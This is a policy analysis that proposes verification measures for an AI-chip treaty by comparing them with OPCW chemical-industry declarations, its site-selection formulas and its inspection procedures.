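Having so many mismatches is harmful because each one becomes weak evidence of an illicit transfer. Suppose that every illicit transfer produced a mismatch. If 70 per cent of honest transfers do too, finding a mismatch multiplies the odds that a transfer is illicit by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. An analyst who had put the odds at one in a thousand would have little reason to change that estimate. If only 3 per cent of honest transfers produced mismatches, finding one would multiply the odds by about 33, which would justify at least a phone call.

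The Schedule 1 figures suggest that such a low error rate is possible. States declared 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals in 2023, and both the sender and the receiver had notified and declared 28 of them. The sample is small and the goods are unusually sensitive, but Schedule 1 transfers are also notified one at a time, whereas the figures for the other two Schedules are annual totals that may combine many shipments by several companies. When two totals disagree, officials first have to find out which shipment caused the difference.

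Sorting out a mismatch can be slow. Some states' laws prevent them from showing trade data to the other government involved, and the OPCW notes that marking the data as "highly protected" can restrict its electronic processing. Even when a query concerns only a state's own sites, the state has 90 days to send a first reply, which may only say what it is doing to prepare a full one. In the earlier example of diverted AI chips, inspectors had about three months to detect the loss of 3,200 chips, and one exchange of letters could take that long.

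### A declaration for a fab

A chip treaty should base the duty to declare on equipment rather than output. An OCPF can leave the list when its production drops below the threshold, even if every reactor is still in place. The same rule would leave a serious gap for fabs, because a violator may need an EUV scanner for less than a day. Any site with an EUV or immersion DUV scanner, including research laboratories, warehouses and the toolmaker's own premises, should therefore declare it. Fabs with only older scanners should declare those too, if only so that falsely claiming to have no newer ones would itself be a violation.

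The declaration might contain six entries:

| Entry | What the fab reports | Who else has a record | What a comparison could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Serial number, model, position in the building, and whether the machine is running | The toolmaker, from deliveries, servicing and spare parts | A scanner that is missing or was never declared |
| Wafer starts | Wafers entering each production line every month | Suppliers of blank wafers | Large undeclared production |
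| Process generation | Finest line spacing, and the number of EUV and immersion DUV layers | Makers of photomasks, and customers that design chips for the process | A fab more advanced than it claims |
| Products | A code for each chip design, whether it is restricted, and the numbers of good and scrapped chips | The customer that ordered the chips | AI processors reported as phone processors |
| Transfers | Each shipment of wafers, chips or scanners, with serial numbers and the recipient | The recipient, the packaging company and customs | Goods that left but never arrived |
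| Planned changes | New lines, and scanner deliveries or removals, before they happen | The toolmaker and construction companies | An unannounced expansion |

The scanner entry is the easiest to verify. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV scanners, and its customers depend on it for parts and maintenance. Inspectors could compare a site's declared serial numbers with ASML's records without visiting either. Immersion DUV scanners are harder to verify because they are more numerous, have been on sale for longer and can be resold. The first declaration would matter most for these, because a machine that nobody lists at the start will not show up later as missing.

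The treaty should define a site's process generation by line spacing and the number of layers, which inspectors could check on a wafer. Names such as "3-nanometre" are marketing labels and do not measure any particular feature of the chip.

Some entries can also be checked against one another. In the invented example, one EUV fab processes 20,000 wafers a month, each with 20 EUV layers, so it needs 400,000 EUV exposures. At 3,000 exposures a day, a scanner makes 90,000 in a 30-day month, so the fab should need about four and a half scanners running at full speed. Declaring five would be plausible, but eight would give the fab enough spare capacity for another 16,000 wafers a month, and inspectors could reasonably ask what the extra machines were for.

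This method is not very precise. The 80 wafers that would yield 3,200 restricted chips need 1,600 exposures, or 0.4 per cent of the fab's monthly total. One day of maintenance on one scanner would account for more than that. Records of blank wafers are no more precise, because fabs also use them for tests. These two comparisons could expose a hidden production line but would probably miss a small diversion. To detect a small diversion, inspectors would need the serial numbers of individual chips, and would have to match the chips that left the fab with those that reached a customer.

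A chip agreement could easily have the same trouble with trade figures as the OPCW. A fab may send 1,000 finished wafers to a company in a second country, which cuts them up, packages the good chips and sends them to a third. If each wafer yields 40 good chips, the first country would report an export of 1,000 items and the third an import of 40,000. The OPCW's handbook describes a similar problem with a flame retardant, a blend of two Schedule 2 chemicals that some states declare as one substance and others as two. Chip negotiators could avoid some of these mismatches by requiring both sender and recipient to report each shipment individually, within days, with the serial numbers of the wafers or chips inside.

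Comparisons are useful only if the two records are independent. When a design company in one country orders chips from a fab in another, its order book is a check on the fab's account. Intel and Samsung make many chips of their own design, so for those the fab and the customer are the same company. A state might also control both the fab and the design company, or build its own scanners, in which case the toolmaker's list would come from the government under suspicion. Inspectors would need to put more effort into visiting sites where outside records are weak.

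The form would also contain valuable secrets. A chipmaker's scrap rate shows how well its process works, and a rival could use a list of products and quantities to work out what the chipmaker's customers plan to sell. OPCW forms have a column in which states mark the confidentiality of each entry, and a chip treaty could use a similar column to limit who sees what. Other members might see scanner numbers and locations, while only the inspectorate would see wafer starts and scrap rates. Reporting output in broad ranges, as OCPFs do, would protect companies better but would make most of the comparisons in the table impossible.

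A yearly declaration would be enough to track buildings, but it could arrive long after diverted chips had been used. Monthly production figures and advance notice of scanner movements would suit the deadlines better, though they would add to the burden. About a quarter of states file even their yearly chemical declarations late, so the treaty should also specify what happens when a fab's figures do not arrive. An early inspection would be a sensible default, because otherwise withholding figures would be an easy way to gain time.

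### How many fabs there are

No government or international body publishes a register of the world's fabs. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, sells a database called the World Fab Forecast. Its December 2024 edition listed more than 1,500 facilities and production lines, some of them only planned. That is more than five times the 300 in the invented example, but it includes sites that make LEDs, sensors and power components, and many that have no advanced scanners.

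SEMI's published figures on location give capacity, not the number of fabs in each country. In June 2024 it forecast that world capacity would be 33.7 million wafers a month in 2025, measured in 200-millimetre equivalents. China had 30 per cent of this capacity, Taiwan 17, South Korea 16, Japan 14, the Americas 9, Europe and the Middle East 8, and Southeast Asia 5. These shares are a poor guide to who can make AI chips, because a wafer of simple power switches counts the same as a wafer of AI processors. Chip production using EUV lithography takes place in far fewer places, mainly Taiwan and South Korea, with some in the United States, Japan and Ireland.

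Any count also depends on what qualifies as one fab. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, gives a single fab number to a group of large buildings that it opened in phases. The OPCW has the same difficulty with chemical sites, where confusing a "plant" with a "unit" within it is among the most common errors. If a treaty based the number of inspections on the number of fabs, a state could reduce its share by declaring a whole campus as one fab. Declaring each building separately, with a permanent code that stays the same if the owner changes, would prevent this.

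### Which chemical class each kind of fab resembles

The invented example has 30 EUV fabs, about as many as the world's 28 Schedule 1 facilities, and they would worry the treaty's members most. In other ways they are closer to Schedule 2 sites, which are commercial and have to declare production capacity and actual quantities. But strict rules for EUV fabs would affect some of the most valuable production in the world, while strict rules for Schedule 2 affect a small market. States reported about 9,300 tonnes of international trade in Schedule 2 chemicals in 2023, compared with 569,000 tonnes in Schedule 3 chemicals.

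The 120 fabs with immersion DUV resemble the OCPFs that handle phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, since both already have part of what a violator would need. The number of exposures per layer deserves particular attention at these fabs, because such a fab would print a restricted chip by using repeated exposures. OCPF declarations have no comparable entry.

The 150 fabs with older tools look like the remaining OCPFs, except that a chemical plant may be able to make something forbidden with the equipment it already has, while an older fab would first need a better scanner. The older fab's most important declaration is therefore that it has no such scanner, and for EUV the toolmaker's delivery records could support this at very little cost. A fab's category can also change on the day a new scanner is installed, whereas a chemical site's category depends on what it makes over a whole year.

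These 150 older fabs could file a short form listing their scanners and approximate output, with all 300 fabs still open to inspection. This would be safer than making the older fabs declarable but not inspectable, as the OPCW does with chemical sites between its two thresholds. That exemption might appeal to negotiators because it would halve the number of sites open to inspection, but any state that wanted to hide a scanner would know where to put it.

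## Choosing which sites to visit

Keeping all 300 fabs open to inspection would deter cheating only if each had some chance of a visit. The OPCW has the same difficulty on a larger scale, since it inspects only about one in 32 of its OCPFs each year. The treaty requires it to pick them at random, but lets it weight the selection by geographic spread, what it knows about each site, and proposals from member states. The members have not agreed how to handle proposals, so the method in force since January 2012 leaves proposals out. In the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011), the Director-General calls the method an interim measure for that reason.

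The OPCW began inspecting OCPFs in 2000. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) explains that the OPCW used to choose a state first, giving each an equal chance, and then a site within that state. A site in a state with four OCPFs was therefore 16 times as likely to be visited as a site in a state with 64. Since 2008 the OPCW has drawn sites in a single step, and states with more sites can expect more visits. In 2012 it revised the method to try to send inspectors to the sites most relevant to the treaty, without asking states to declare anything new.

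### The relevance score

The OPCW gives every OCPF a relevance score, A15, which it calculates from the site's declaration and inspection history:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | The number of plants |
| M | The site's yearly output | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
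| G | The site's main product groups | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Whether any plant makes a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if so, otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the number of years divided by 10 |

The exponent on N gives more weight to sites with many plants, which have more equipment that their owners could put to another use. Nine plants count for 27 times as much as one. For G, the product groups that include medicines and pesticides get a 7, while those for alcohols, dyes and soap get a 1. Some pesticides are chemically very similar to nerve agents. In 2011 the OPCW reassigned the product groups to match what inspectors had found on earlier visits, which was the only change from the previous score, A14.

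M is unusual because the largest sites get the same value as the smallest. The OPCW's note gives no reason, but it is probably that plants of different sizes work differently. A plant that makes tens of thousands of tonnes a year usually runs a single product continuously through equipment designed for it, and would be expensive to convert. Sites in the middle band more often make batches of several products in the same reactors, which is probably how someone would make a chemical weapon alongside legitimate products. Small sites may be just as flexible but have less capacity. The rule is crude because M describes the whole site, so a small, flexible plant on the same site as a huge commodity plant also gets the lower value.

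One site has four plants, makes 5,000 tonnes a year, sells mainly pesticides, uses phosphorus and has never been inspected. Its score is 4^1.5 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176. Another site has one plant, makes 500 tonnes of dye a year, uses none of the three elements and has also never been inspected. It scores 1. If the pesticide site raised its output above 10,000 tonnes, its score would fall to 392. If inspectors had instead visited it two years earlier, it would score 235.

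The score depends on the accuracy of the site's declaration. If the pesticide site reported its four plants as one, its score would drop from 1,176 to 147. The information is also old by the time inspectors use it. The OPCW selected sites for its 2022 visits using the declarations it held on 5 November 2021. These covered activity in 2020, so they were between one and three years out of date when inspectors arrived.

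A more serious weakness is that A15 estimates only what a site could make. Warning signs such as late declarations, unexplained trade figures and problems at the last inspection do not raise it.

### Four pools and a weighted draw

The OPCW sorts sites into four pools instead of simply visiting those with the highest scores. It ranks each state's uninspected OCPFs by score and divides them into thirds, with the highest scores in pool A, the next in pool B and the lowest in pool C. It then merges all the states' A pools into one, and does the same for B and C. Sites that have already been inspected go into pool D. According to Gulay and Forman, these include sites that also handle scheduled chemicals and were inspected for that reason.

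The OPCW ranks sites within each state, so a site with a score of 20 may be in pool A in one country and pool C in another. It rounds the size of a state's top third to the nearest whole number, the middle third up and the bottom third down. If a state has only one uninspected site, that site therefore goes into pool B, even if its score is 1,176.

The OPCW first reserves a share of its visits for pool D, which covers repeat visits. This share was 5 per cent from 2005 to 2011 and had risen to 20 per cent by 2015. Of the remaining visits, 85 per cent go to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C. In 2015 the OPCW had a budget for 169 OCPF inspections, so it reserved 34 for pool D and had 135 left, of which about 115 went to pool A. The few visits to pools B and C are meant as a deterrent, so that no site can be sure of avoiding inspection.

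Within each pool, every state receives two kinds of points:

geographic points = 1 + ½ × √(number of the state's sites in the pool)

technical points = 1 + ½ × √(sum of those sites' A15 scores)

A state's chance in each draw is the average of its share of all geographic points and its share of all technical points. The square roots prevent a few large states from receiving nearly all the visits. A state with 100 sites in the pool gets 6 geographic points, only four times as many as a state with one site.

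Suppose pool A contained sites from just three states:

| State | Sites in pool A | Sum of scores | Geographic points | Technical points | Chance in each draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 64 | 6,400 | 5 | 41 | 52.0% |
| Medium | 16 | 900 | 3 | 16 | 25.5% |
| Small | 4 | 1,296 | 2 | 19 | 22.5% |

The small state has 2 of the 10 geographic points (20 per cent) and 19 of the 76 technical points (25 per cent). The average of the two gives it a 22.5 per cent chance of selection in each draw, although it has fewer than 5 per cent of the sites. Ten draws would lead, on average, to about two visits to its four sites and about five to the large state's 64.

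The final step divides each state's chance among its sites. Every site gets an equal part of the geographic share and a part of the technical share in proportion to its score. Suppose the small state's four sites score 1,176, 63, 49 and 8. For the highest-scoring site, the geographic part is 20 ÷ 4, or 5 per cent, and the technical part is 25 × 1,176 ÷ 1,296, or 22.7 per cent. The site's chance in each draw is the average of the two, 13.8 per cent. The lowest-scoring site has a 2.6 per cent chance, about a fifth of the highest's, although its score is 147 times smaller.

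Before the official draw, staff check the data, run several simulations and correct any errors they find. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program.

### Limits for each state

The treaty also caps the combined number of inspections a state must accept each year at its Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. The cap is three plus 5 per cent of the number of such sites, or 20 if that is lower. A state with 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections. The cap reaches 20 at 340 sites, so a state with 1,000 sites has the same cap as one with 340.

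Inspections of Schedule 1 and 2 sites do not count towards the cap. India's National Authority recorded 22 industry inspections in 2023, more than the maximum of 20, but six were at Schedule 2 sites. Only the other 16, one at a Schedule 3 site and 15 at OCPFs, counted.

The OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states that oversees its work, added guidelines in October 2011. Under these guidelines, at least half of the states with inspectable sites, and if possible 60 per cent, should receive an industry inspection each year. No state should go more than about eight years without one. Sites that have never been inspected should have priority.

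The cap and the square roots both shift visits from large states to small ones. When the draw picks more sites in a state than the cap allows, the OPCW gives the extra visits to sites in other states, in the order the draw selected them. In the plan for 2022, Asian states had 59 per cent of inspectable OCPFs but 51 per cent of the visits, while Eastern European states had 4 per cent of the sites and 8 per cent of the visits.

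### How much the score matters in practice

According to the OPCW, the pools direct inspectors towards relevant sites. Its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) gives median scores of 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C. Sites with scores of 100 or more made up 22 per cent of all inspectable OCPFs but 40 per cent of the visits planned for 2022. However, the report also found that A15 had no significant effect on which sites inspectors visited within a pool. The 2020 and 2022 reports of the same title had found this too. The table compares the sites in pool A with those the OPCW visited or planned to visit.

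| Year | Group | Score below 10 | Score from 10 to below 100 | Score of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | All sites in pool A | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| 2019 | Sites visited | 18% | 48% | 35% |
| 2021 | All sites in pool A | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| 2021 | Planned visits | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 2022 | All sites in pool A | 14% | 49% | 37% |
| 2022 | Planned visits | 25% | 33% | 42% |

The lowest-scoring sites received far more than their share of visits in all three years, whereas a score that worked well would have given them less than their share. This can happen because the formula can favour a low-scoring site in a small state over a high-scoring site in a large one. In the three-state example, the small state's site with a score of 8 has a 2.6 per cent chance in each draw, while a site in the large state with a score of 100 has a 0.8 per cent chance. The cap widens this gap.

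The 2011 note forecast that 54 per cent of visits would go to sites with scores of 100 or more. The share was 31 per cent in 2019, 37 per cent in the plan for 2021 and 40 per cent in the plan for 2022. Part of the shortfall arises because a first visit moves a site into pool D, so the most relevant sites leave pool A faster than the others. The OPCW gave this as a possible reason for the decline between 2017 and 2019.

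The OPCW now judges the method less harshly, although the finding has not changed. In 2020 it concluded that the method only "partially" met its goals, and recommended adjusting the probabilities to favour the most relevant sites in each pool. In 2022 and 2023 it said that the method met its goals. Its 2019 changes had addressed other complaints by making quick repeat visits to the same site less likely and increasing the number of states that received visits.

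The number of states due for an OCPF visit rose from 37 in 2019 to 46 in the plan for 2020, then fell to 40 and 41 in the next two plans. The 2022 plan for all industry inspections covered 42 of the 79 states with inspectable sites (53 per cent). This met the Council's minimum but not its preferred level.

A larger problem is that by 2022 three-quarters of the 79 states had few or no uninspected sites left, and another 15 would soon join them. The OPCW expected only four or five to keep a large number. The largest number in any one state was about 350 in each of pools A, B and C. If one state had the most in all three pools, it had roughly 1,000 uninspected sites, which would take half a century to inspect at 20 visits a year. The Council's guidelines give priority to uninspected sites and also call for a wide geographic spread. These aims will conflict once most uninspected sites are in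 a few countries, because inspectors will have to either keep returning to those countries or revisit sites they already know.

The OPCW used to issue a review of its site-selection method every February or March. Its public lists of notes for the first half of 2024 and for January to March 2026 include no new review, but gaps in the numbering suggest that it does not publish every note.

A better score would need better data. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the OPCW's scientific advisers, says that nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that file declarations use non-standard formats, some handwritten, so staff have to type in the figures. It recommends using AI to digitise declarations and flag anomalies for staff to examine, and suggests AI could also produce risk assessments for planning inspections. But the OPCW has struggled even with ordinary software. The upgrade of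 its industry database was 40 per cent complete at the end of 2024, against a target of 60 per cent, partly because of staff shortages, according to its *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025).

### Schedule 2 sites

The OPCW chooses which Schedule 2 sites to inspect by judging risk. The treaty's verification annex requires it to consider the danger posed by the chemical, the characteristics of the site, the kind of work done there and the results of earlier inspections. The OPCW decides how often to return and how thorough each inspection is, and must prevent the site from predicting exactly when inspectors will come. No site has to accept more than two inspections a year, but the treaty doesn't limit the total for each state.

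This approach lets inspectors act on what they learn. They can return sooner to a plant whose records were confusing, whereas a visit to an OCPF lowers its A15 score whatever they find. Schedule 2 sites are also inspected at a much higher rate. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 42 inspections at Schedule 2 sites and 137 at OCPFs, although OCPFs outnumber Schedule 2 sites by more than ten to one.

Choosing sites by officials' judgement is harder to defend against a charge of bias than choosing them by a published formula. A government that receives many visits can check a formula's arithmetic, but it has to trust officials' assessments of risk. States seem willing to do so when there are a few hundred sites and a treaty names the chemicals. They might be less willing if officials were choosing among thousands of ordinary factories.

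### Applying the OPCW's cap to fabs

In the invented example, the OPCW's cap of three visits a year plus 5 per cent of a state's fabs would allow six visits to the state with 60 fabs and three to the state with five. The limit for all 12 states together would be about 51 visits (12 × 3 plus 5 per cent of 300), slightly fewer after rounding. An inspectorate with money for 30 visits would stay well below that total but could still reach the limit in the state with the most fabs.

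The cap would therefore let inspectors visit a tenth of the largest state's fabs in a year and more than half of the smallest state's. The OPCW's geographic points would have a similar effect, because the largest state has 12 times as many fabs as the smallest but would get only 2.3 times as many points.

The annual limit on visits to each state matters more for chips than for chemicals because advanced production is so concentrated. If the 30 EUV fabs were spread in proportion to all fabs, the largest state would have six of them, and its six permitted visits would be just enough to inspect each one once a year. If it had 15, inspectors could reach each one only every two and a half years, even if they ignored the state's other 45 fabs. The treaty would then prohibit visiting every EUV fab annually, even though 30 visits a year would be enough to do so.

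The simplest remedy is to exempt EUV fabs from the cap, as the OPCW does with Schedule 1 and 2 sites, and instead limit the number of visits to each one. The cap could still apply to the other 270 fabs, because a state might reasonably want protection from repeated visits to factories of little concern.

### A relevance score for fabs

Most of the factors in A15 have an equivalent for chips, but the score should also reflect how far inspectors can trust the declaration. One possible version is:

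F = E × S × R × Q × T

| Factor | What it measures | Value | Nearest factor in A15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | The best scanner on the site | 20 for EUV, 5 for immersion DUV, 1 for older tools | G and P |
| S | Spare capacity | 2 if the scanners could handle at least half as many wafers again as the fab declares; otherwise 1 | N and M |
| R | Independence of outside records | 2 if the fab makes its own company's chips, or its government controls the toolmaker; otherwise 1 | None |
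| Q | Open questions | 3 if a declaration is late or a query is unanswered; otherwise 1 | None |
| T | Time since the last visit | ½ if it was within the past year; otherwise 1 | A |

An EUV fab scores 80 (20 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 1) if it declares eight scanners when its output needs about four and a half, makes its own company's chips, has no open queries and was last inspected two years ago. An immersion DUV fab with an overdue declaration and nothing else unusual scores 15, and a fab with only older tools and good records scores 1.

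The weights are judgements, as are the sevens and threes in A15. Spare capacity replaces total size because a violator needs only a small part of a fab's output. Hiding 80 wafers is easier in a large fab than in a small one, but not by enough to justify an exponent like the one on N.

T should fall much less than A does after an inspection. A is 0.1 a year after an inspection, which is tolerable for a chemical site that inspectors may not see again for decades. A fab could divert thousands of chips within three months of an inspection, so its managers should not be able to assume that inspectors will stay away for the next few years.

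To make the score count, the inspectorate should draw fabs in direct proportion to it, without the OPCW's square roots or its equal division among sites. If every factor except E were 1, the 30 EUV fabs would have a combined score of 600, the 120 immersion DUV fabs would also have 600, and the 150 older ones would have 150. Thirty visits would then divide as follows:

| Class of fab | Visits a year | Approximate chance for each fab |
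|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.3 | 44% |
| Immersion DUV | 13.3 | 11% |
| Older tools only | 3.3 | 2% |

A state might be tempted to hide an immersion DUV scanner in an older fab if the chance of a visit is only 2 per cent. Doubling the weight for older fabs would raise their chance to 4 per cent and lower the chance for EUV fabs from 44 to 40 per cent. Treaty designers may accept this trade-off for immersion scanners, because second-hand machines are hard to trace. For EUV scanners, the toolmaker's records are a better safeguard than a few more visits.

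The inspectorate should also draw fabs for inspection more often than once a year. Under the OPCW's calendar, a fab that installed an EUV scanner in January could keep its old score for two years. Monthly declarations and a draw every three months would keep the delay short.

### Fairness between states and fairness between fabs

Drawing sites by score alone would spread inspections very unevenly across states. Suppose the state with the most fabs has 15 that use EUV, 25 that use immersion DUV and 20 that use older tools, while the state with the fewest has five, all using older tools. The first state would have a fifth of the world's fabs but could expect about ten of the 30 visits. The second could expect a visit every nine years, slightly over the eight-year limit in the OPCW's guidelines.

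States have good reasons to object to this. A government will accept inspectors more readily if its rivals must too, and a state that is never inspected could become a convenient place for a partner to hide equipment. Regular visits also keep national officials in practice. But each visit made for balance takes one away from a more worrying fab. The table compares four rules for allocating the 30 visits. Where a state has a reserved visit, the score determines which of its fabs inspectors see.

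| Rule | Visits a year, largest state | Chance for an EUV fab there | Visits a year, smallest state | Chance for a fab there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 9.9 | 44% | 0.1 | 2% |
| Score, with one reserved visit to each state every four years | 9.2 | 41% | 0.4 | 7% |
| Score, with one reserved visit to each state every year | 6.9 | 31% | 1.1 | 21% |
| Score, with the OPCW's cap of six for the largest state | 6.0 | 27% | 0.1 | 3% |

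Visiting every state once in four years would use only three of the 30 visits, but a state that had gone three years without a visit would know that one was coming, though not which fab the inspectors would choose. Reserving a visit for every state each year would use far more of the visits, and an older fab in the smallest state would be two-thirds as likely to be visited as an EUV fab in the largest.

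The cap offers the worst trade-off of the four. It gives almost nothing to the smallest state, since most of the visits it frees go to other states with advanced fabs. An EUV fab in one of those states would have a 53 per cent chance of a visit, about twice the chance of an identical fab in the largest state. Chipmakers in the smaller states could reasonably complain that a competitor in the largest state faced fewer inspections only because its country had more factories. For a company, fairness means being treated the same as rivals with similar equipment, and a draw by score comes closer to that than a quota for each country.

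Negotiators might still need a cap to persuade the largest state to join, because its refusal would put a third of the total score beyond inspection. They could set the cap at 10 or 12 visits instead of six, which would reassure that state's government without changing the inspection plan in most years.

The designers of a fab inspection regime should be reluctant to let states nominate sites for routine inspections, a practice that OPCW members have never agreed on. Nominations could draw on national intelligence that isn't in any declaration, but they would also let a government send inspectors to a competitor's most valuable fab year after year without giving anything up or having to accuse anyone.

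## Carrying out an inspection

The pesticide site from the earlier example, with its four plants and relevance score of 1,176, is the kind of OCPF that the OPCW's selection method should favour. Suppose the site is in Britain and is drawn for inspection. Inspectors will then have at most 24 hours there to check its declaration and look for any Schedule 1 chemical.

### Notice and preparation

The OPCW notifies the government of an inspection, and the government tells the company. Under the general rules of the treaty's verification annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the notice must give the site, the inspectors' names and their arrival time. The government has an hour to acknowledge it. The government can reject individual inspectors when the OPCW first proposes them, but cannot remove anyone from a team after receiving notice. Britain's National Authority telephones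 the company as soon as the notice arrives, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK government's guide for inspected firms.

The treaty requires notice of at least 120 hours (five days) before inspectors reach an OCPF or Schedule 3 site, and at least 48 hours (two days) for a Schedule 2 site. In practice, companies may now get more notice. According to Spiez Laboratory's *OPCW Industry Inspections* (2025), a set of training slides for Swiss companies, notice for all three classes comes at least ten days before the inspectors land. The OPCW also lists an "increase in notification days" among the subjects its members discussed in 2024.

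Governments use this time to help the company get ready. *Verification*, by India's National Authority, explains that Indian officials travel ahead of the inspectors to prepare the site and its opening presentation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which escorts inspectors at American companies, offers similar help. Its *Lessons learned from industry inspections* recommends planning the tour in advance so that it avoids sensitive areas. Most companies have never been inspected and need the help, but it also means that inspectors rarely see anything the host government has not had a chance to look at first.

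### Briefing, tour and physical inspection

The team usually has two to four inspectors. British officials meet them at the airport, check their sealed equipment bags against an approved list, and must get them to the site within 12 hours. Two civil servants and a technical adviser from Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, escort them throughout.

The company begins with a briefing, which may last up to three hours and does not count towards the inspection's 24 hours. The inspectors need it because an OCPF declaration contains almost nothing about what the site makes or how. They usually take a short tour next and then agree an inspection plan with the company.

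Inspectors walk through the production plants, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment areas. They may also ask to see the first-aid room, the fire station and the security office, because anyone making nerve agents would need unusual precautions. BIS lists signs that inspectors and companies commonly discuss, including armed guards, decontamination equipment, enclosed process areas, the metals used in the reactors, and medical staff prepared to treat exposure to Schedule 1 chemicals. Many legitimate plants have some of these, so the company has to explain why it has them. The more substantial ones are good evidence because an owner could not easily remove them before a visit.

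Inspectors may interview any employee, but a government representative attends and can object to questions. Inspectors are not allowed to operate the equipment, although they can ask staff to run it. If they want a photograph, their hosts take it and keep a copy.

### Records and managed access

The annex's general rules entitle inspectors to see any records they consider relevant, but the rules for each class of site take precedence. Part IX of the annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows inspectors to see records at an OCPF only if the inspectors and the host state agree that this would help. Companies generally show them. In Britain, inspectors check records from the previous calendar year and the current year to date.

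These checks do not have to be precise. The pesticide site makes 5,000 tonnes a year and has declared only that its output is between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes. BIS considers spot checks of production logs, maintenance records and utility reports sufficient to confirm a range like this. An undeclared batch of a few tonnes would not move the site out of its range. The OPCW visits about one in 32 OCPFs a year, so inspectors would on average see an OCPF's records for only one or two years in every 32.

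Managed access refers to the rules that let a site hide commercial secrets while showing inspectors what they need to see. Staff can put away unrelated papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit the number of inspectors who enter a sensitive area. They can also offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet from many. BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* includes the option to "hide in place", which means leaving an item where it is and planning the route to avoid drawing attention to it.

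The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious. A company that hides something must still show that it is complying with the treaty. But at an OCPF the host state can manage access even to the plants that make the declared chemicals, and inspectors need its agreement to see other parts of the site. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, the Indian National Authority's training manual for escorts, describes an OCPF inspection as "usually in the nature of a site tour".

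### Sampling

Analysing a sample is the most direct way to test for a Schedule 1 chemical. Site staff take the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors then analyse it on site with instruments that separate the mixture and compare each compound with an OPCW database of about 4,700 chemicals. Sampling usually adds two people to the team and requires about 20 square metres of laboratory space. If the result is unclear, the OPCW can send samples to at least two outside laboratories, but it needs the host state's consent to send samples from an OCPF.

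The OPCW took samples in only six of its 200 industry inspections in 2024. The number of inspections with sampling had already fallen from 11 in 2015 to six in 2019, before the pandemic, and was zero in 2021 and 2022. In the other 194 inspections in 2024, the teams had to judge from what they saw, read and heard whether Schedule 1 chemicals were absent.

### The agreed findings

Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors give their hosts a written account of their findings. The standard form has one column for what the site declared and another for what the inspectors verified. The company can correct mistakes and ask the team to remove business secrets. The team leader and a government representative sign the document, but the representative's signature means only that the government has noted the contents. Before the team leaves, British officials make sure that the inspectors have erased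 their hard drives and aren't taking any documents without the company's consent.

The treaty allows ten days for the final report, though in Britain it usually takes about two weeks. The Director-General must receive it, with any comments from the host state, within 30 days of the inspection. The report is confidential, and the OPCW does not give the site a pass or fail grade.

### How a Schedule 2 visit differs

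The table compares the rules for OCPFs with those for Schedule 2 sites in Part VII of the annex, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes online.

| | OCPF | Schedule 2 site |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 120 hours | 48 hours |
| Time limit, unless the state agrees to more | 24 hours | 96 hours |
| Written agreement on procedures | Only if the state asks for one | Within 90 days of the first inspection, unless both sides think it unnecessary |
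| Records | By agreement | Access as needed to check production and rule out diversion |
| Sampling | Optional | Required |
| Purpose | Check the declaration and the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals | The same, plus check quantities and rule out diversion |

The inspectors ask for a material balance covering the three previous years and the current year to date. For a chemical that the plant makes and sells, the calculation is:

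opening stock + production = shipments + closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 20 tonnes, makes 300 and ends with 30 should have records of 290 tonnes leaving. Inspectors trace the annual figure back to the sheets that operators filled in at the time for some of the batches. The company has to explain any gap, which may come from waste or material left in drums. The IAEA does a similar calculation for uranium, but its inspectors weigh and sample the material themselves, whereas OPCW inspectors depend mainly on the company's paperwork.

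In practice, inspectors take fewer samples than the rules require. They took samples during only six inspections in 2024, but visited 42 Schedule 2 sites that year, so they took none at 36 or more of those sites.

### Two ways to read the 2024 results

Inspectors can record three kinds of problem. The mildest is a recommendation to give further information in future declarations, which they made in 108 of the 200 inspections in 2024. According to the UK government, these recommendations typically concern the owner's name, the number of plants, the product codes or the production range. The OPCW treats such errors as minor, but all these details except the owner's name are used to calculate the relevance score, so errors in them affect which sites inspectors visit.

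An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious. It might be a plant the company failed to declare, or badly wrong production figures. Inspectors recorded such issues in 11 inspections.

The most serious finding is an "uncertainty". Inspectors record one if missing records prevent them from completing a material balance, or if they do not get enough access to confirm that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The Director-General must then ask the state for an explanation and inform the Executive Council if the doubt remains. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2024.

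The results may mean that the chemical industry complies. A pesticide company would risk a great deal for little gain by making nerve agents. Inspectors found something to correct in more than half of their visits, so they were evidently paying attention. Hiding a weapons programme would also take more than false paperwork, because workers and people living nearby would need protection. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) reports 4,891 industry inspections up to the end of August 2025, and no member state had asked for a challenge inspection by then.

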